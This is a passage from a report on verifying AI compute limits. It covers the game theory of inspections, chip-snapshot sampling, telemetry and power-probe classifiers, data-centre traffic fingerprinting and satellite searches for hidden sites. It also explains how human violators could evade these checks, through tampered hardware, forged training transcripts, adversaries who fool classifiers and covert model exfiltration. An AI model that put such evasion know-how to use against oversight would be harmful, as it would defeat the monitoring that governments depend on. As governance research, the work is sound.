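Supporters of a halt want a low threshold because they do not know where danger begins and cannot undo a mistake. Barnett thinks a threshold works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and every model below the limit is safe. Better training methods undermine both conditions, so Barnett would also restrict research into them, and doubts that governments could otherwise restrain AI for more than a few months. Restrictions on research would also be hard to verify, but if they worked, the threshold could fall more slowly than the tenfold rate implies.

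A low threshold has the drawback of covering many developers. Pistillo and colleagues counted over 200 models above 10^23 FLOP in 2024 and thought a limit that low unwarranted, because smaller general-purpose models had not posed extreme risks. This is a good argument against imposing paperwork on their developers, but it is weaker against a halt, whose supporters want to act before such a risk appears.

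Erben and colleagues instead want a threshold that identifies the 10 to 20 most advanced models, so that a regulator can see what is coming. They recommend raising the European figure to 10^26 and reviewing it twice a year. One option is to keep it at a tenth of the largest known run, which would already put it at about 5×10^25. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* that France and Germany had also pushed for a higher figure, mainly to spare local companies. Bertuzzi (2026) reported in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* that the Commission had still not committed to a change in April 2026, although tens of models were about to cross the threshold.

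The detection threshold has to rise over time for a warning system but fall for a halt. A warning system tracks the largest runs, which have grown about fivefold a year, so its threshold of 10^26 FLOP would become 2.5×10^27 in two years. A halt has to account for the falling amount of compute needed to reach a fixed capability. If that amount fell tenfold a year, the halt's threshold would drop from 10^24 FLOP to 10^22 over the same period. The warning system's task gets easier because it looks for ever larger clusters, but it gives no protection against a capability that was at the frontier two years ago and now takes little compute to reach.

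Some critics doubt that computation is a usable proxy. The computer scientist Sara Hooker argued in 2024 that smaller models often outperform larger ones and that the legal figures have no clear scientific basis. Ansari (2026) adds in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the European and American rules rely on developers' own figures, with no independent technical check. Erben and colleagues accept much of Hooker's criticism but reply that regular reviews can keep the figure up to date and that the Commission can designate a capable small model directly. Pistillo and colleagues likewise treat the threshold as a filter that triggers closer scrutiny rather than as a measure of risk.

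These replies work for models that a regulator can examine, but not for an undeclared run, because the Commission cannot designate a model it has never heard of. Benchmark tests, an alternative to FLOP that Erben and colleagues also consider, have the same weakness because they require a finished model, and a developer can train the model to do badly on them. A limit on spending would measure much the same thing as FLOP (10^25 FLOP costs roughly $7 million by their figures) and would need further adjustment as chips get cheaper. A verifier looking for undeclared runs therefore has to measure computation, however loosely it tracks danger, and allow for the error in its safety margin.

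## How high must the probability of detection be?

Once the verifier knows how large a run it must find, it has to decide how often it can accept missing one. A detection probability applies only to a given run size and detection time. It also depends on the adversary, since a firm that forgot to file a report is easier to catch than a state that has studied the monitoring system. The percentages below are for detecting a party that knows how the system works, early enough for someone to respond.

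### When cheating stops paying

The usual argument for a particular probability is deterrence. According to *Timely inspection and deterrence* (2001), inspections deter when the inspected party expects to gain less from violating the rules than from obeying them. Suppose an undetected violation leaves that party better off by G than compliance would, and a detected one leaves it worse off by L. If the probability of detection is p, the expected value of cheating is

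(1 − p) × G − p × L

which is zero or less when

p ≥ G / (G + L)

A detection probability of 10% is enough to deter a state whose loss, L, is nine times its gain, G, but the verifier needs 90% if G is nine times L. Of the IAEA's three levels, 20% would deter a state whose loss was four times its gain, 50% a state whose loss equalled its gain, and 90% a state whose loss was a ninth of its gain.

A firm with a turnover of $40 billion would face a maximum European fine of $1.2 billion, or 3% of turnover. If hiding a run saved the firm $300 million in paperwork and delay, a detection probability of 20% would deter it. If the run gave the firm a lead over its competitors worth $10.8 billion, deterrence would require a detection probability of 90%. Losing access to the European market would add to L, perhaps by more than the fine. A state that expects a decisive military or economic lead has an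 even larger G, and no court can fine it.

The formula assumes that a violator loses its gain once the verifier catches it. That is doubtful for a trained model, which the violator can copy. If the violator keeps a share k of the gain and pays a penalty P, the condition becomes

p ≥ G / ((1 − k) × G + P)

If the penalty equals the gain from the violation, deterrence requires a detection probability of 50% when a violator who is caught keeps none of the gain, 67% when it keeps half, and 100% when it keeps everything. If the penalty is worth less than what the violator keeps, no detection probability deters it.

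*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) applies this reasoning to two countries that have agreed to pause frontier AI. In its illustrative units, each country values survival at 1 and control of the technology at 4. A secret advance is worth 0.7 more than compliance if the rival never responds, and 1.5 less if the rival discovers it in time and resumes its own development. To deter a secret advance, the probability of timely detection must therefore be at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32%.

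Gan states that no evidence guides the values assigned to survival and control, so the model is more useful for showing what changes the required probability of detection than for setting its value. If control is worth 8 instead of 4, the same payoff formulas give a required probability of 50%. Deterring a country that expects 40% of the control in an open race, instead of half, requires a 43% probability. The threat to respond also has to be credible. In a version where racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, the leading country would rather keep waiting than resume development, so at first no amount of monitoring deters its rival.

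A single detection probability will therefore not suit every inspected party. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, describe a dispute over this at the IAEA, whose administrators wanted one figure for states with different incentives. The statistician Carl Bennett said the administrators were "looking for a technical solution of a political problem".

### Deterrence and reassurance

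A detection probability high enough to deter a country from cheating may still be too low to reassure its rivals. At Gan's 32%, a country that cheats anyway, perhaps because its leaders overestimate what they would gain, has a 68% chance of going undetected. A rival that will tolerate only a 10% chance of missing a violation needs a detection probability of at least 90%, however severe the penalties.

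A high probability of detection can be expensive. In Gan's model, discoveries occur at random at a rate that depends on spending, and raising the probability from 32% to 90% takes six times as much monitoring. The most monitoring that either country would pay for gives only about a 49% chance of detection within the 12 months available for a response. The price of monitoring would have to fall by more than two thirds before 90% was affordable.

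A duty to report can probably rely on deterrence alone, because a regulator that misses a run mainly loses information. A ban on dangerous models needs a higher probability of detection if a single undetected run could do irreversible harm.

### Why inspections have to be unpredictable

Researchers have studied these choices as inspection games since the 1960s. *Inspection games in arms control* (Avenhaus, Canty and colleagues, 1996) defines an inspection game as a mathematical model in which an inspector checks whether another party meets a legal obligation it may want to break. The aim is to find an inspection scheme that induces the party to comply. The survey *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) also covers auditing and environmental monitoring.

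If a verifier can inspect ten of 100 data centres a month and always visits the same ten, the detection probability at the other 90 is zero. If it draws ten at random, the probability is 10% everywhere, which is enough to deter any operator with nine times as much to lose as to gain, provided that inspectors never miss a violation. Inspection dates need to be unpredictable for the same reason. Rothenstein and Zamir (2002), in *Imperfect Inspection Games Over Time*, show that a fixed inspection date cannot be part of an equilibrium (a pair of strategies that neither side can improve on alone), because the operator would start just after the inspector left.

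In the simplest game, the verifier inspects with probability G/(G + L), where G is the other party's gain from undetected cheating and L is its loss if caught. This leaves that party indifferent between cheating and complying, and it cheats just often enough to make inspections worth their cost. If an inspection costs the verifier 1 and catching a violation is worth 20, the party cheats 5% of the time. Heavier penalties let the verifier inspect less often but do not reduce the rate of cheating. *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) finds this "paradox of penalties" in its own model of auditing, though it notes that later work has questioned how well the result holds up in repeated games.

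The verifier can escape the paradox by announcing an inspection rate slightly above G/(G + L) and keeping to it even when nobody seems to be cheating. Compliance then becomes the better choice. Game theorists call this inspector leadership. Avenhaus and Krieger point out that a verifier can credibly announce its plans in this way, while a party that intends to cheat cannot. A treaty could support the commitment by fixing the inspection budget in advance.

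It should not fix a yearly quota of visits that the inspected party can count. Von Stengel (2014), in *Recursive Inspection Games*, analyses an inspector with a limited number of inspections to spread over a longer series of periods. Suppose there are 12 months, the penalty equals the gain, and an inspection always catches a violation in the same month. For a party planning one violation, von Stengel's formula gives these results:

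| Inspections in 12 months | Violator's expected gain, as a share of the full gain |
|---|---|
| 1 | 85% |
| 3 | 55% |
| 6 | 18% |
| 9 | 1% |

If the inspector commits to the random schedule, the other party complies as long as inspections remain. After the last inspection it can violate freely, and the reference run takes only 29 days. The inspector should therefore always keep some inspections in reserve.

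The verifier does not need precise values of G and L to choose its schedule. In many of the models that Avenhaus and Krieger analyse, the same random schedule is right whether or not the inspected party complies. The values matter when the verifier decides whether the planned number of inspections is enough, and a cautious verifier would then assume a large G.

### Two violations among a thousand sites

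False alarms limit how high the verifier can push the detection probability. Suppose 1,000 buildings could house a hidden data centre and two of them do. A survey that flags 90% of buildings with a hidden data centre and 5% of those without one will flag, on average, 1.8 of the two violations and about 50 of the other 998 buildings. Only about 3.5% of the flagged buildings would be violations.

The verifier can deal with this by following up in stages, with the cheapest test first. In this example, every stage has the same error rates, and its mistakes are unrelated to those of the other stages:

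| Stage | Sites examined | Violations flagged | False alarms | Share of flagged sites that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Satellite survey | 1,000 | 1.8 | 50 | 3.5% |
| Study of power, purchase and staff records | 52 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 39% |
| On-site inspection | 4 | 1.5 | 0.1 | 92% |

Inspectors visit only about four sites, and nearly everything they confirm is a real violation. However, each of the three stages misses a tenth of the real violations that reach it, so the whole procedure detects only 73% of them. To reach 90% overall, each stage would have to detect about 96.5%. Setting the early tests loosely and accepting more false alarms from them therefore makes sense, as long as the verifier has enough analysts to work through the results.

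Looking for smaller hidden facilities produces more false alarms because, as Koopmanschap and Barten note, there are more candidate buildings. With 10,000 candidates, the same survey would produce about 500 false alarms. The verifier could get back to 50 by cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.5%, but a stricter test would also miss more violations.

False alarms weaken deterrence too if they lead to punishment. When an honest party has a probability a of suffering the full penalty by mistake, compliance is worth less, and the condition becomes

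p ≥ (G + a × L) / (G + L)

For a party whose loss is nine times its gain, the required probability of detection rises from 10% to 14.5% if the false-alarm probability a is 5%, and to 55% if a is 50%. A signal should therefore lead to an inquiry before a penalty. Avenhaus and Canty observe in *Inspector Leadership* that both sides have an interest in avoiding false alarms, and that the great majority of inspected parties obey the rules.

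A false alarm can help a violator even if it leads only to an inquiry. Rothenstein and Zamir model an inspector with one secret inspection per period. A false alarm reveals that this inspection is over, so the operator's best response is to start violating at once. Rothenstein and Zamir also assume that further investigation always settles whether an alarm was justified. This is optimistic for AI, since a chip keeps no trace of last month's work and an inquiry at a known data centre could be inconclusive.

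### Combining several methods

No single method needs to reach the target alone. Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, list ten methods, from satellite images to reports by the chips themselves, and compare the combination to slices of Swiss cheese, where one slice covers the holes in another. If the methods fail independently, the chance that at least one of them detects a violation is

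1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × (1 − p₃) …

Three methods with detection probabilities of 50%, 40% and 30% all miss a violation with a probability of 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.7 = 21%, so together they detect 79%. This applies only to methods that could each catch the same violation, so monitors on known chips do not count towards finding hidden ones. (Adding up probabilities over the several sites of one distributed run is a separate calculation.)

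The 79% is too high if the methods tend to fail together. Suppose that in 30% of cases a single deception, such as a convincing cover story, defeats all three. With the same individual probabilities, the combined figure falls to 65%. In the worst case, where the two weaker methods catch nothing that the strongest one misses, it is 50%. The methods can also fail together without deception. Satellite heat images and electricity records both depend on a site's power use, so both are likely to miss a small site.

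More methods also produce more false alarms. If each of the three methods has a false-alarm rate of 5% and the verifier investigates whenever any of them gives a signal, it will investigate about 143 of every 1,000 innocent sites. If it requires signals from at least two methods, the number falls to about seven, but the detection probability drops from 79% to 35%. The looser rule is usually better for a first screening, since later stages can remove false alarms but cannot find a violation the screening missed.

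Baker and colleagues make the most detailed case for redundancy. They propose six "largely independent" layers of verification, each of which could in principle check compliance on its own:

- security features built into AI chips
- devices that intercept the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure physical quantities such as power use
- whistleblower programmes
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence

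If the six layers were independent and each had only a 30% chance of detecting a violation, together they would have an 88% chance of detecting it. This is a strong argument for using many layers, even if each is mediocre.

But the six layers may not be as independent as that calculation requires. Baker and colleagues say that whistleblower programmes depend on the number and loyalty of accomplices, and that interviews depend on how well those accomplices lie. A small, loyal team could defeat both. The first three layers all rely on hardware that the inspected party might tamper with, and Baker and colleagues expect that party to be able to circumvent them until there is much more research and testing. If the three technical layers always failed together, and so did the three that rely on people, six layers each with a 30% chance of detection would amount to two, with a combined probability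 of 51%. A verifier should therefore test whether one deception can defeat several layers before it multiplies the probabilities.

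## How can an undeclared run on known chips be caught, and how many chips must be checked?

If each known chip keeps some record of its work, the verifier can calculate its detection probability from the number of chips it checks. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, proposed a way to create such a record and calculated how many chips inspectors would have to examine. (Chinchilla is a language model that DeepMind trained in 2022.) Much of the scheme needs hardware that nobody has built yet, but the calculation applies to almost any method of checking known chips.

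### Snapshots, inspections and transcripts

In this scheme, a chip's firmware, its built-in low-level software, briefly pauses the chip at random moments and copies the model weights (parameters) in its memory. The timing must be random so that the owner can't prepare for a snapshot. A large model is spread across many chips, so each snapshot contains only a piece of it. The owner stores the copy. The firmware computes a hash, a short fingerprint that no longer matches if anyone alters the copy, and saves it where the owner can't rewrite it.

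The verifier picks chips at random from a register, and inspectors examine them in the data centre or at a neutral site. They check the serial number, which confirms that the owner still has the chip, then read the stored hashes and look for signs of tampering. Shavit thinks remote reports from the chips might deter most owners, but not a state, because someone with unlimited physical access to a chip can defeat its security features. Doing so usually leaves damage that an inspector can see.

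For each hash, the owner must produce the matching snapshot and a training transcript containing the training data in order, the settings, and intermediate versions of the model. Even a piece of a large model contains millions of numbers, so two different training histories are very unlikely to produce the same piece. A genuine transcript therefore shows how large the run was. Owners must keep transcripts for small runs too, because a snapshot alone does not show the run's size.

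One incriminating chip is enough to expose a run, even if thousands of others took part. Inspectors therefore need to examine only a sample.

### The sampling formula

To find at least one incriminating snapshot with probability p, inspectors must examine s chips in every checking period:

s = (T_m / T) × log(1 − p) / log(1 − q)

where q = H / (a × T × C) × (1 − e^(−f × T_m))

The values below are those behind one entry in Shavit's table of results, for a run of about 10^25 FLOP.

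| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| p | Detection probability | 90% |
| H | Run size | 9.9×10^24 FLOP |
| a | FLOP per chip per day | 8.64×10^19 (an H100 at full speed) |
| T | Length of the run | 365 days |
| C | Chips in the stock | 100,000 |
| f | Snapshots per chip per day | 0.1 |
| T_m | Checking period | 30 days |

The run needs H / (a × T) chips, which is 314 here, so a randomly drawn chip has a 0.314% chance of having taken part. If each chip logs a snapshot every ten days on average, a participating chip has a 95% chance of logging at least one in a 30-day period. The product of these probabilities is q, the chance that a single inspection finds evidence, which is about 0.3%. At that rate, 771 inspections have a 90% chance of detecting the run. A year-long run spans about 12 checking periods, so multiplying 771 by T_m / T gives about 63 inspections per period.

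The IAEA's formula for sampling containers gives nearly the same answer. If 314 of 100,000 items were false, the formula would give a sample of 731 items. The two answers differ almost entirely because one in twenty participating chips has no snapshot to find.

A 50% chance of detection would take 232 inspections a year, and a 99% chance would take about 1,540. The size of the stock matters more, since hiding the same run among 10 million chips raises the number of inspections needed for a 90% chance from 771 to 77,200 a year. A run of about 10^26 FLOP in a stock of 100,000 chips is much easier to find, requiring 60 inspections a year.

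### Why the guarantee starts at twice the legal threshold

In Shavit's scheme, H is also the legal threshold. A snapshot from the first H FLOP of a run doesn't prove a violation, because the developer could legally have stopped there. A run that ends just above H leaves little time for a chip to log an incriminating snapshot. Shavit therefore guarantees the chosen probability only for runs of at least 2H, where the second H FLOP provide the evidence. By the same arithmetic, a system designed to detect a 2H run 90% of the time would detect a run of 1.1H only about 21% of the time, one of 1.5H about 68% of the time, and one of 3H 99% of the time.

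The detection threshold is therefore twice the legal one. Shavit suggests that this may not matter much, because models improve slowly with extra computation, so a developer gains little from a run less than twice the legal limit. That is reasonable if the legal threshold includes a safety margin. If it does not, the verifier can apply the rule starting at half the run size it is worried about, which doubles the number of inspections.

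A violator could also use fewer chips for longer. Each inspection is then less likely to hit a participating chip, but there are more inspections during the run, and the two effects nearly cancel out. Suppose a run uses 10,000 of 100,000 chips for one month, every participating chip has a snapshot, and inspectors examine 22 chips a month. The probability of detection is 90%. If the run instead uses 1,000 chips for ten months, inspectors examine 220 chips in that time, and the probability is still 89%. Shavit finds that stretching a run up to a hundredfold lowers the detection probability by less than 5%. Using more chips for a shorter time only helps the inspectors, because about the same number of snapshots is then spread over more chips.

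Under the formula, the verifier would discover a run within one checking period after it ends. That may be too late for a ban on dangerous models, in which case the verifier would have to set H lower and sample while runs are under way.

### Sampling the world's chips

According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), chip makers had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Shavit suggests that an international verifier treat all owners' chips as one stock, which also covers owners who pool their chips for one run. With the same 90% probability, snapshot rate and checking period as before, the formula gives these results:

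| H (FLOP) | Guarantee covers runs from | Inspections a year | Inspectors, at 1,000 chips each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 2×10^26 | 15,000 | 15 |
| 10^25 | 2×10^25 | 150,000 | 150 |
| 10^24 | 2×10^24 | 1.5 million | 1,500 |

Many of these chips are faster than an H100, which does not change the result. With faster chips, there are fewer to draw from, but a violator also needs fewer, so the number of inspections depends only on the total computing power of the stock.

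Shavit puts the IAEA's active inspectors at 280 in 2021. A worldwide check would need about half that many inspectors at 10^25 FLOP, the European threshold, and more than five times the IAEA's total at 10^24, the threshold of the strictest general ban among the proposals above. These estimates rest on Shavit's rough guess that one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, or about four per working day, which leaves out the work of checking transcripts.

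The stock is also growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that it roughly tripled in 2025 and expected similar growth in 2026. At 60 million H100-equivalents, the three rows of the table become 46,000, 460,000 and 4.6 million inspections a year. (On the other hand, only about 16 million of the 20 million were probably in operation at the end of 2025, since installation takes months.)

Under a halt, both a growing stock of chips and better training methods increase the number of inspections needed, because that number is proportional to C / H. If the stock triples in a year while the computation needed for a dangerous capability falls tenfold, the number rises 30-fold. A halt that started at 10^24 FLOP would then need about 46 million inspections after one year, for a stock of 60 million chips. Inspectors cannot do that by hand, so a strict halt would have to rely on automatic reports from nearly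 every chip, or on a much smaller stock. A warning system whose threshold rises fivefold a year would need 40% fewer inspections each year, even if the stock triples annually.

### Which assumptions hold in 2026?

Shavit cautiously assumes that a violator uses every chip at full speed. At 40% utilisation, the violator needs two and a half times as many chips, so the number of inspections needed to catch a 10^25 FLOP run falls from 150,000 to about 61,000. Training on 8-bit numbers would instead double the number of inspections, because an H100 handles them about twice as fast as 16-bit ones.

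Logging that an owner cannot secretly alter is still missing. Shavit warned in 2023 that many of the chips already sold lacked the necessary security features and that it might be impossible to add them later. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, still list protected readings, signed reports and verified monitoring software as requirements for a working system. Their own system only reads simple measurements from the chip, which is less demanding than saving snapshots of a model.

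There is no complete chip register either. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* contains public estimates based on company disclosures and analysts' reports. It lists a significant minority of computing power under "Other" and leaves out chips smuggled into China. Inspectors would need serial numbers and addresses, and random sampling cannot find a run on chips missing from the register. But most of a register could be compiled quickly because, by Epoch AI's estimate, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025.

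The scheme also needs a reliable test for forged transcripts, which Shavit left as an open problem after other researchers had defeated early versions. Shavit also saw no straightforward way to distinguish training from other work done on AI chips, such as climate modelling, and accepted that some chips would have to be exempt at first. Much of the later research has concerned these two gaps.

### Re-running sampled work

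Repeating a whole training run to check its transcript would take as much computation as the run itself. Shavit instead adapts Proof-of-Learning, a procedure that Jia and colleagues published in 2021. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring intermediate versions of the model, repeats the training between them, and checks that the resulting weights roughly match those of the later version.

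Random checks can also test a data centre's entire work log. The reference run would take up just under 10% of a month's chip time at a site with 100,000 H100s. If the owner hid the run behind false log entries that always failed when re-run, checking 23 equal-sized pieces of work at random would have a 90% chance of exposing it. A site ten times as large would need about 240 checks for the same chance. Either sample is a tiny share of the site's total work, so re-running it can take relatively little computing even if each check takes a lot.

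The owner will not want to hand over its data and models, so Scher and Thiergart would do the re-running in a data centre that both sides trust not to leak, which they call "a tall order". In Shavit's version, the trusted cluster has no connection to the outside world. The owner brings the data, the cluster checks them against the hashes recorded earlier, and the verifier learns only whether the test passed.

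Comparing the results is hard because, as *SciCheck* (2026) explains, two honest runs with different random starting points end with different and equally valid parameters. Recording the starting point and the order of the data removes some of the difference, but results still vary between types of chips, which round numbers differently and add them in a different order. *OVIG* (2026) therefore compares the adjustments made during training and accepts differences up to a limit based on honest runs. Too strict a limit would fail honest developers, but loosening it could let a forgery through. It may be better to remove the differences between chips, and *ReplayAudit* (2026) cites a method called Hawkeye that reproduces the matrix multiplications of Nvidia chips exactly on an ordinary processor.

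Other work aims to reduce the computation needed for checking. In *Training Witnesses* (2026), the developer first commits to a compact record of the training and the verifier then replays randomly chosen steps, which greatly reduces that computation. *ReplayAudit* seals a record of the model's error and the size of each update, and uses these to decide which stretches of training to replay.

Several of these methods are designed for a customer who pays someone else to train a model and wants proof that the work was done as agreed. Even a perfect check of one declared run reveals nothing about undeclared runs unless the declared work accounts for nearly all of the site's chip time.

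### Recording a data centre's traffic

Another approach is to record everything that enters and leaves a data centre. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, presents a design for a device that sits on the data centre's links to the outside world. The device hashes all the traffic and sends only the hashes to the verifier, while the owner keeps the data.

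Later, the verifier selects some of the hashes. The owner must send the original data to a secure facility, which runs the declared model on the recorded inputs and checks whether the output produces the same hash. If enough outputs match, the verifier can conclude that the declared work left too little chip time for a hidden run. The device also splits the light in the optical fibres, so each side can watch what the other receives and neither has to trust a processor that the other controls.

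Cankaya and colleagues calculated the storage needed for a site with 100,000 H100-generation chips serving a language model at full capacity. On pessimistic assumptions, a year's traffic would require the owner to store about 1,260 petabytes (1.26 million terabytes) of data and the verifier to store about 200 petabytes of hashes. Hard drives for the owner's share would cost about €22.5 million, less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. The calculation does not include the facility for re-running work.

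Nobody had built or tested the complete device when the paper appeared in April 2026, although its main components are already in use elsewhere. Cankaya and colleagues expect that a small team of engineers could build a demonstration model in a few months.

The device makes it harder to get a model out of the building after a hidden run, but does not directly prevent the run. Even with the device in place, Cankaya and colleagues estimate that hidden information could leave a fully used site of 200,000 chips at up to 40 megabits a second, enough to extract a one-terabyte model in less than three days. Most of this leak would disappear if the facility could reproduce a model's output exactly, and they point to software from DeepSeek that makes this possible with little loss of speed. The design also relies on the recorded links being the only way out of the site, which somebody would have to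 verify by physical inspection.

### Classifying work from telemetry

A verifier could also try to recognise training while it happens. For the same amount of text, training takes about three times as much computation as running the finished model, because training also requires calculating how to adjust the parameters. This affects a chip's power use, temperature and memory traffic, all of which Nvidia's chips already measure. These readings, called telemetry, do not expose the model or its data, so owners have less reason to object to them than to snapshots.

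Rahman and Tajdari took nine of these readings once a second during 1,404 runs on nine types of chip. The work included training, inference and unrelated tasks such as video processing and scientific simulation. They used the readings to build a classifier that detects whether a chip is training, with an accuracy of 98.2%. It detected 98.9% of training and wrongly flagged 3.06% of other work. It was also at least 99% accurate on undisguised work on types of chip not used to build it, which helps a verifier that cannot collect examples from every new product. Accuracy falls, in some tests to below 50%, against an adversary who knows how the classifier works.

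An error rate of 3% adds up at a large site. If a million H100s ran only inference for a month, the classifier would mislabel about 900,000 chip-days as training, the equivalent of three reference runs. The verifier could subtract the expected errors only if it knew the error rate for that site's work very precisely. Telemetry is therefore more useful for deciding where to inspect than for proving that a large site did no undeclared training.

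The owner's software also reads out the telemetry and could report false values. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this by clamping a probe around the power cables of an Nvidia H200 chip and measuring the current from outside. Their classifier used five-second recordings to distinguish training from inference and other work, with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen before. The verifier owns the probe, but somebody has to install it and protect it from tampering. Gargiulo and Kulp tested only one chip.

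The monitor in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* uses a similar probe but learns only from declared work, so it needs no examples of training. In a test on one H200, it detected all 188 episodes of training hidden among inference, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. The model in the test was very small, at 168 million parameters. The monitor also needs a clean recording of the declared work, because a corrupted one can make it miss training without any sign of a problem. Running known training as a test exposes some of these failures but not all.

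The verifier could probe only a sample of chips, because Shavit's sampling argument applies here too. If the reference run used 10,000 of a million chips, and a probe recognised training 97% of the time, about 240 randomly placed probes would have a 90% chance of detecting it. Their positions would have to change unpredictably, for the same reason that inspection dates do. If each probe raised one false alarm every 8.8 hours, 240 probes would raise about 650 a day, far too many to investigate. But a chip that trained for weeks should set off alarms repeatedly, so the verifier could demand a persistent signal before sending anyone to the site.

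## How small a hidden group of chips can be found?

Snapshots, probes and random inspections work only on chips that the verifier already knows about. To find others, it can search for the building that houses them or compare the number of chips ever made with the number it can account for. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that searching for buildings works down to around 10,000 H100-equivalents, as long as nobody is trying to hide the buildings. It becomes much harder at 1,000, and at 100 there are almost no signs to look for.

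### Why small sites are hard to see

How small a group can be found depends mainly on its cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 MW of heat but fits into roughly 2,000 square metres, the size of a supermarket. It usually needs tall cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, which are economical only above 5 to 10 MW. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, but only 3% of smaller ones do, so a row of towers beside a supermarket-sized building is unusual enough to notice.

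A site a tenth as large can use air-cooled chillers, the same long boxes that hospitals, hotels and supermarkets have on the roof or beside the building. A hundred H100-equivalents fit inside a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Typical cooling | Share of US commercial buildings with such cooling | Data centres worldwide that draw at least this much power |
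|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers | 3% of those up to 18,500 m² have a tower | 335–1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | 3% have central chillers | Roughly 1,325–30,000 |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Packaged air-conditioning units | 43% | 10,000–30,000 |

Three per cent of the nearly six million commercial buildings in the United States have a central chiller, which is well over 100,000 buildings. Many small buildings also have some kind of cooling tower, usually a compact one on the roof. A tall array on the ground next to a small building gives away a 10 MW site, but a 1 MW site has no combination as unusual.

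Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. A utility would notice a constant load of 10 MW, but it would see the same pattern at smelters, chip factories, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines, of which American officials have identified 137. At 1 MW, similar customers also include large hospitals and cold-storage warehouses, and at 0.1 MW there are millions of similar customers. The data centre counts in the table come from a 2023 study by Pilz and Heim, who thought their figure for sites above 10 MW was probably too low because it missed many Chinese and company-owned sites.

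Comparing electricity records with overhead images shortens the list of suspected sites. A paper mill, for example, has a steady load but does not look like a data centre. However, the verifier can get electricity records only if the utility cooperates, and needs access to the airspace to fly drones over a site. It can use satellites without anyone's permission, so they are the main tool for checking an unwilling state.

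Documents can also help locate data centres. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data centre database describes a search that starts with news reports and company announcements. The researchers then check satellite images for cooling equipment, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation. Because diesel generators pollute the air, operators normally need a permit, and the application often lists the number and power of the generators. After reading that Amazon had data centres in Madison County, Mississippi, the researchers searched satellite images of the county and found a large area of freshly cleared land. They recognised the buildings there because they resembled those at an Amazon site in Indiana.

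Koopmanschap and Barten reported in July 2026 that Epoch AI had located facilities holding 15% of the world's AI chips. By 3 December 2026, Epoch AI put its coverage at 46% of global AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval of 30% to 79%. The large increase suggests that big sites had been missed for lack of effort rather than because they were hard to see. But Epoch AI concentrates on the largest sites and warns that the many data centres below 100 MW could together hold significant computing capacity. Its catalogue is therefore weak evidence of how well a determined search would do between 10 and 100 MW, where Koopmanschap and Barten expect it to succeed.

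Some larger sites that nobody is hiding also lack the usual signs. Amazon's standard data centre has no obvious cooling fans outside, yet it can hold tens of thousands of the company's own Trainium chips. Epoch AI expects this design to become less practical as chips are packed more densely.

### How much one satellite test can show

The figure of 10,000 depends heavily on a single test. In 2025 Joshua Clymer published a classifier for recognising data centres in satellite images. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, the classifier found every site in the test above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones (3.2, 1.2, 0.5 and 0.5 MW).

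Four misses are weak evidence that the classifier can't detect small sites. If it could find half of them, it would still miss four in a row one time in 16. At 95% confidence, the result only rules out detection probabilities above about 53%. The test also had no sites between 3.2 and 10 MW (about 3,200 to 10,000 H100-equivalents), so detection might start to fail anywhere in that range.

The perfect score above 10 MW needs similar caution. Showing with 95% confidence that a classifier finds at least 90% of large sites takes 29 detections without a miss, and showing that it finds at least 99% takes 299. Koopmanschap and Barten quote no false-alarm rate either. They acknowledge that their number comes from one piece of open research and that more effort might reveal smaller facilities.

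A researcher could improve on this fairly easily by taking a few hundred known data centres between 1 and 20 MW, mixing them with hospitals, warehouses and factories, and measuring both error rates at each size. This would replace the single cut-off with a curve that the designer of a standard could use to find the detection probability for a site of any size. The curve would still only cover sites whose owners are not hiding them.

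Koopmanschap and Barten think that a deliberately hidden site with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents cannot be ruled out, although they consider 100,000 difficult to conceal. They give no detection probability for this case and describe the uncertainty as large. If a verifier suspects a capable state, it therefore can't treat a satellite survey that finds nothing as proof that the state has no hidden site of this size.

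### From the size of a site to the size of a run

A limit on the size of site that a verifier can find does not limit the size of a run, because a run can last longer. The largest run that fits on a site just too small to find is

largest missed run = chips at the smallest detectable site × FLOP per chip per day × days available

The 10,000 H100s of the reference run would reach 10^26 FLOP in about ten months and match the largest known run, at 5×10^26, in four years. The verifier therefore has to decide how long a run it is worried about, and then work out how small a site it must be able to find:

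| Legal threshold (FLOP) | Site needed for a 29-day run (H100s) | Site needed for a one-year run (H100s) |
|---|---|---|
| 10^27 | 1,000,000 | 80,000 |
| 10^26 | 100,000 | 8,000 |
| 10^25 | 10,000 | 800 |
| 10^24 | 1,000 | 80 |

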